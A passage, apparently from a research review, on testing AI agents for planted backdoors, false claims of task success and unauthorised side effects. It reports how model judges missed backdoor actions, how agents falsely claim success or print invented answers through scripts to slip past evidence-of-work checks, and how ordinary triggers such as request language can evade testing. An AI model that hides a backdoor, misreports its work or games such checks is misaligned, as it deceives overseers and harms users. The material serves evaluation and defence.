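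Both checks depend on someone deciding what the agent may do. In SABench, three annotators reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the program's results. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and their majority judgment matched the program's result on 72 of them. On some other changes, they reached no clear majority.

Checks on procedure reveal problems that a list of changes doesn't show, such as a refund issued without the customer's confirmation. They usually need a model judge, and judges that work in one setting can fail in another. Boisvert and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to detect the actions that their backdoors caused. It flagged every one on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-bench it missed them all and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. The researchers attribute the τ-bench result to the planted action, an ordinary call to an outside service that is harmful only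 in context.

Judges also struggle to detect false claims of success. Advani tested five on τ²-bench and measured how well they ranked false claims above real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of episodes for review, it found 72% of the false claims, though half of its flags were false alarms. A classifier trained on either airline or shop episodes did much worse on the other domain. During a benchmark run, however, the tester already knows which episodes failed and only has to check which of them end with a claim of success.

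Sediqin and colleagues checked recorded passes by rerunning the grader, looking for evidence that the agent had worked out its answer, comparing its claims with the outcome, and repeating the task five times. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, survived every check, as did 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was that results changed between runs, which makes a pass unreliable but not improper. They also inserted correct answers into runs that had passed the check for evidence of work. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs when no code had produced the answer, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written it out, so it would usually miss an agent that invented an answer and printed it with a script.

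A false trigger rate is useful if the tester knows the planted behaviour. A tester who doesn't can count any forbidden action in ordinary episodes. A high rate of such actions is good reason to investigate, but an agent with a low rate may still have a backdoor, because a well-made one does nothing when its trigger is absent.

Varied inputs are the only one of these measures that makes a test more likely to include the trigger. Huang and colleagues used ordinary triggers, such as the language of a request or a formal writing style, and most of their backdoors worked nearly every time. One episode in the right language would probably have revealed a backdoor that a thousand episodes in English would miss. Kaur makes the same point with invented numbers. In the example, a test produces harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, while each benchmark prompt has a 0.1% chance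 of producing it from an unsafe agent and a 0.05% chance from a safe one. A single clean result on the test is then as strong evidence of safety as clean results on about 4,400 benchmark prompts.

It therefore makes sense to run some tasks in several languages and styles, with different places, dates and tool results. The agent may do worse in some languages for reasons unrelated to a trigger, so the control should be tested with the same variations. This method can find only triggers based on features that the tester thinks to vary. If the trigger is one particular long string, random variation will almost never produce it.

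All of these measures must be compared with the control, because normal agents also make unauthorised changes. If each agent runs 300 independent episodes, and the control makes such changes in 4% of them and the fine-tuned agent in 10%, the difference is about three times its standard error and is worth investigating. False alarms matter more in deployment, where harm may be rare. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful episode.

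A monitor can also seem effective just because it stops the agent often. Gurram tested one that withheld GPT-4o-mini's answer when a run looked suspicious. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%. When Gurram scored the runs with a more accurate grader, the monitor did worse than withholding answers at random.

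### Why the success rate still matters

Clean performance still has a place in a security test, because some attempts to plant a backdoor do obvious damage. In the studies described earlier, several backdoored models could complete almost none of their ordinary tasks, and heavy tampering in one web experiment cut the success rate roughly in half. Even a small benchmark would reveal damage this large before release.

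The task success rate is also necessary for judging a repair. Huang and colleagues tried to remove unknown backdoors by planting one of their own and then training the model to ignore it. With one version of this method, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the repair is useful because the loss on ordinary tasks was small. Neither rate proves that the backdoor is gone, and the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of a repaired model.

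Developers also need to measure both side effects and task success when deciding whether a safeguard for an ordinary agent is worth using. On a subset of 115 SABench tasks, telling three models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but they reached the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. Only the success rate shows that an agent that never acts is useless, because such an agent has no side effects, makes no false claims and never sets off a backdoor.
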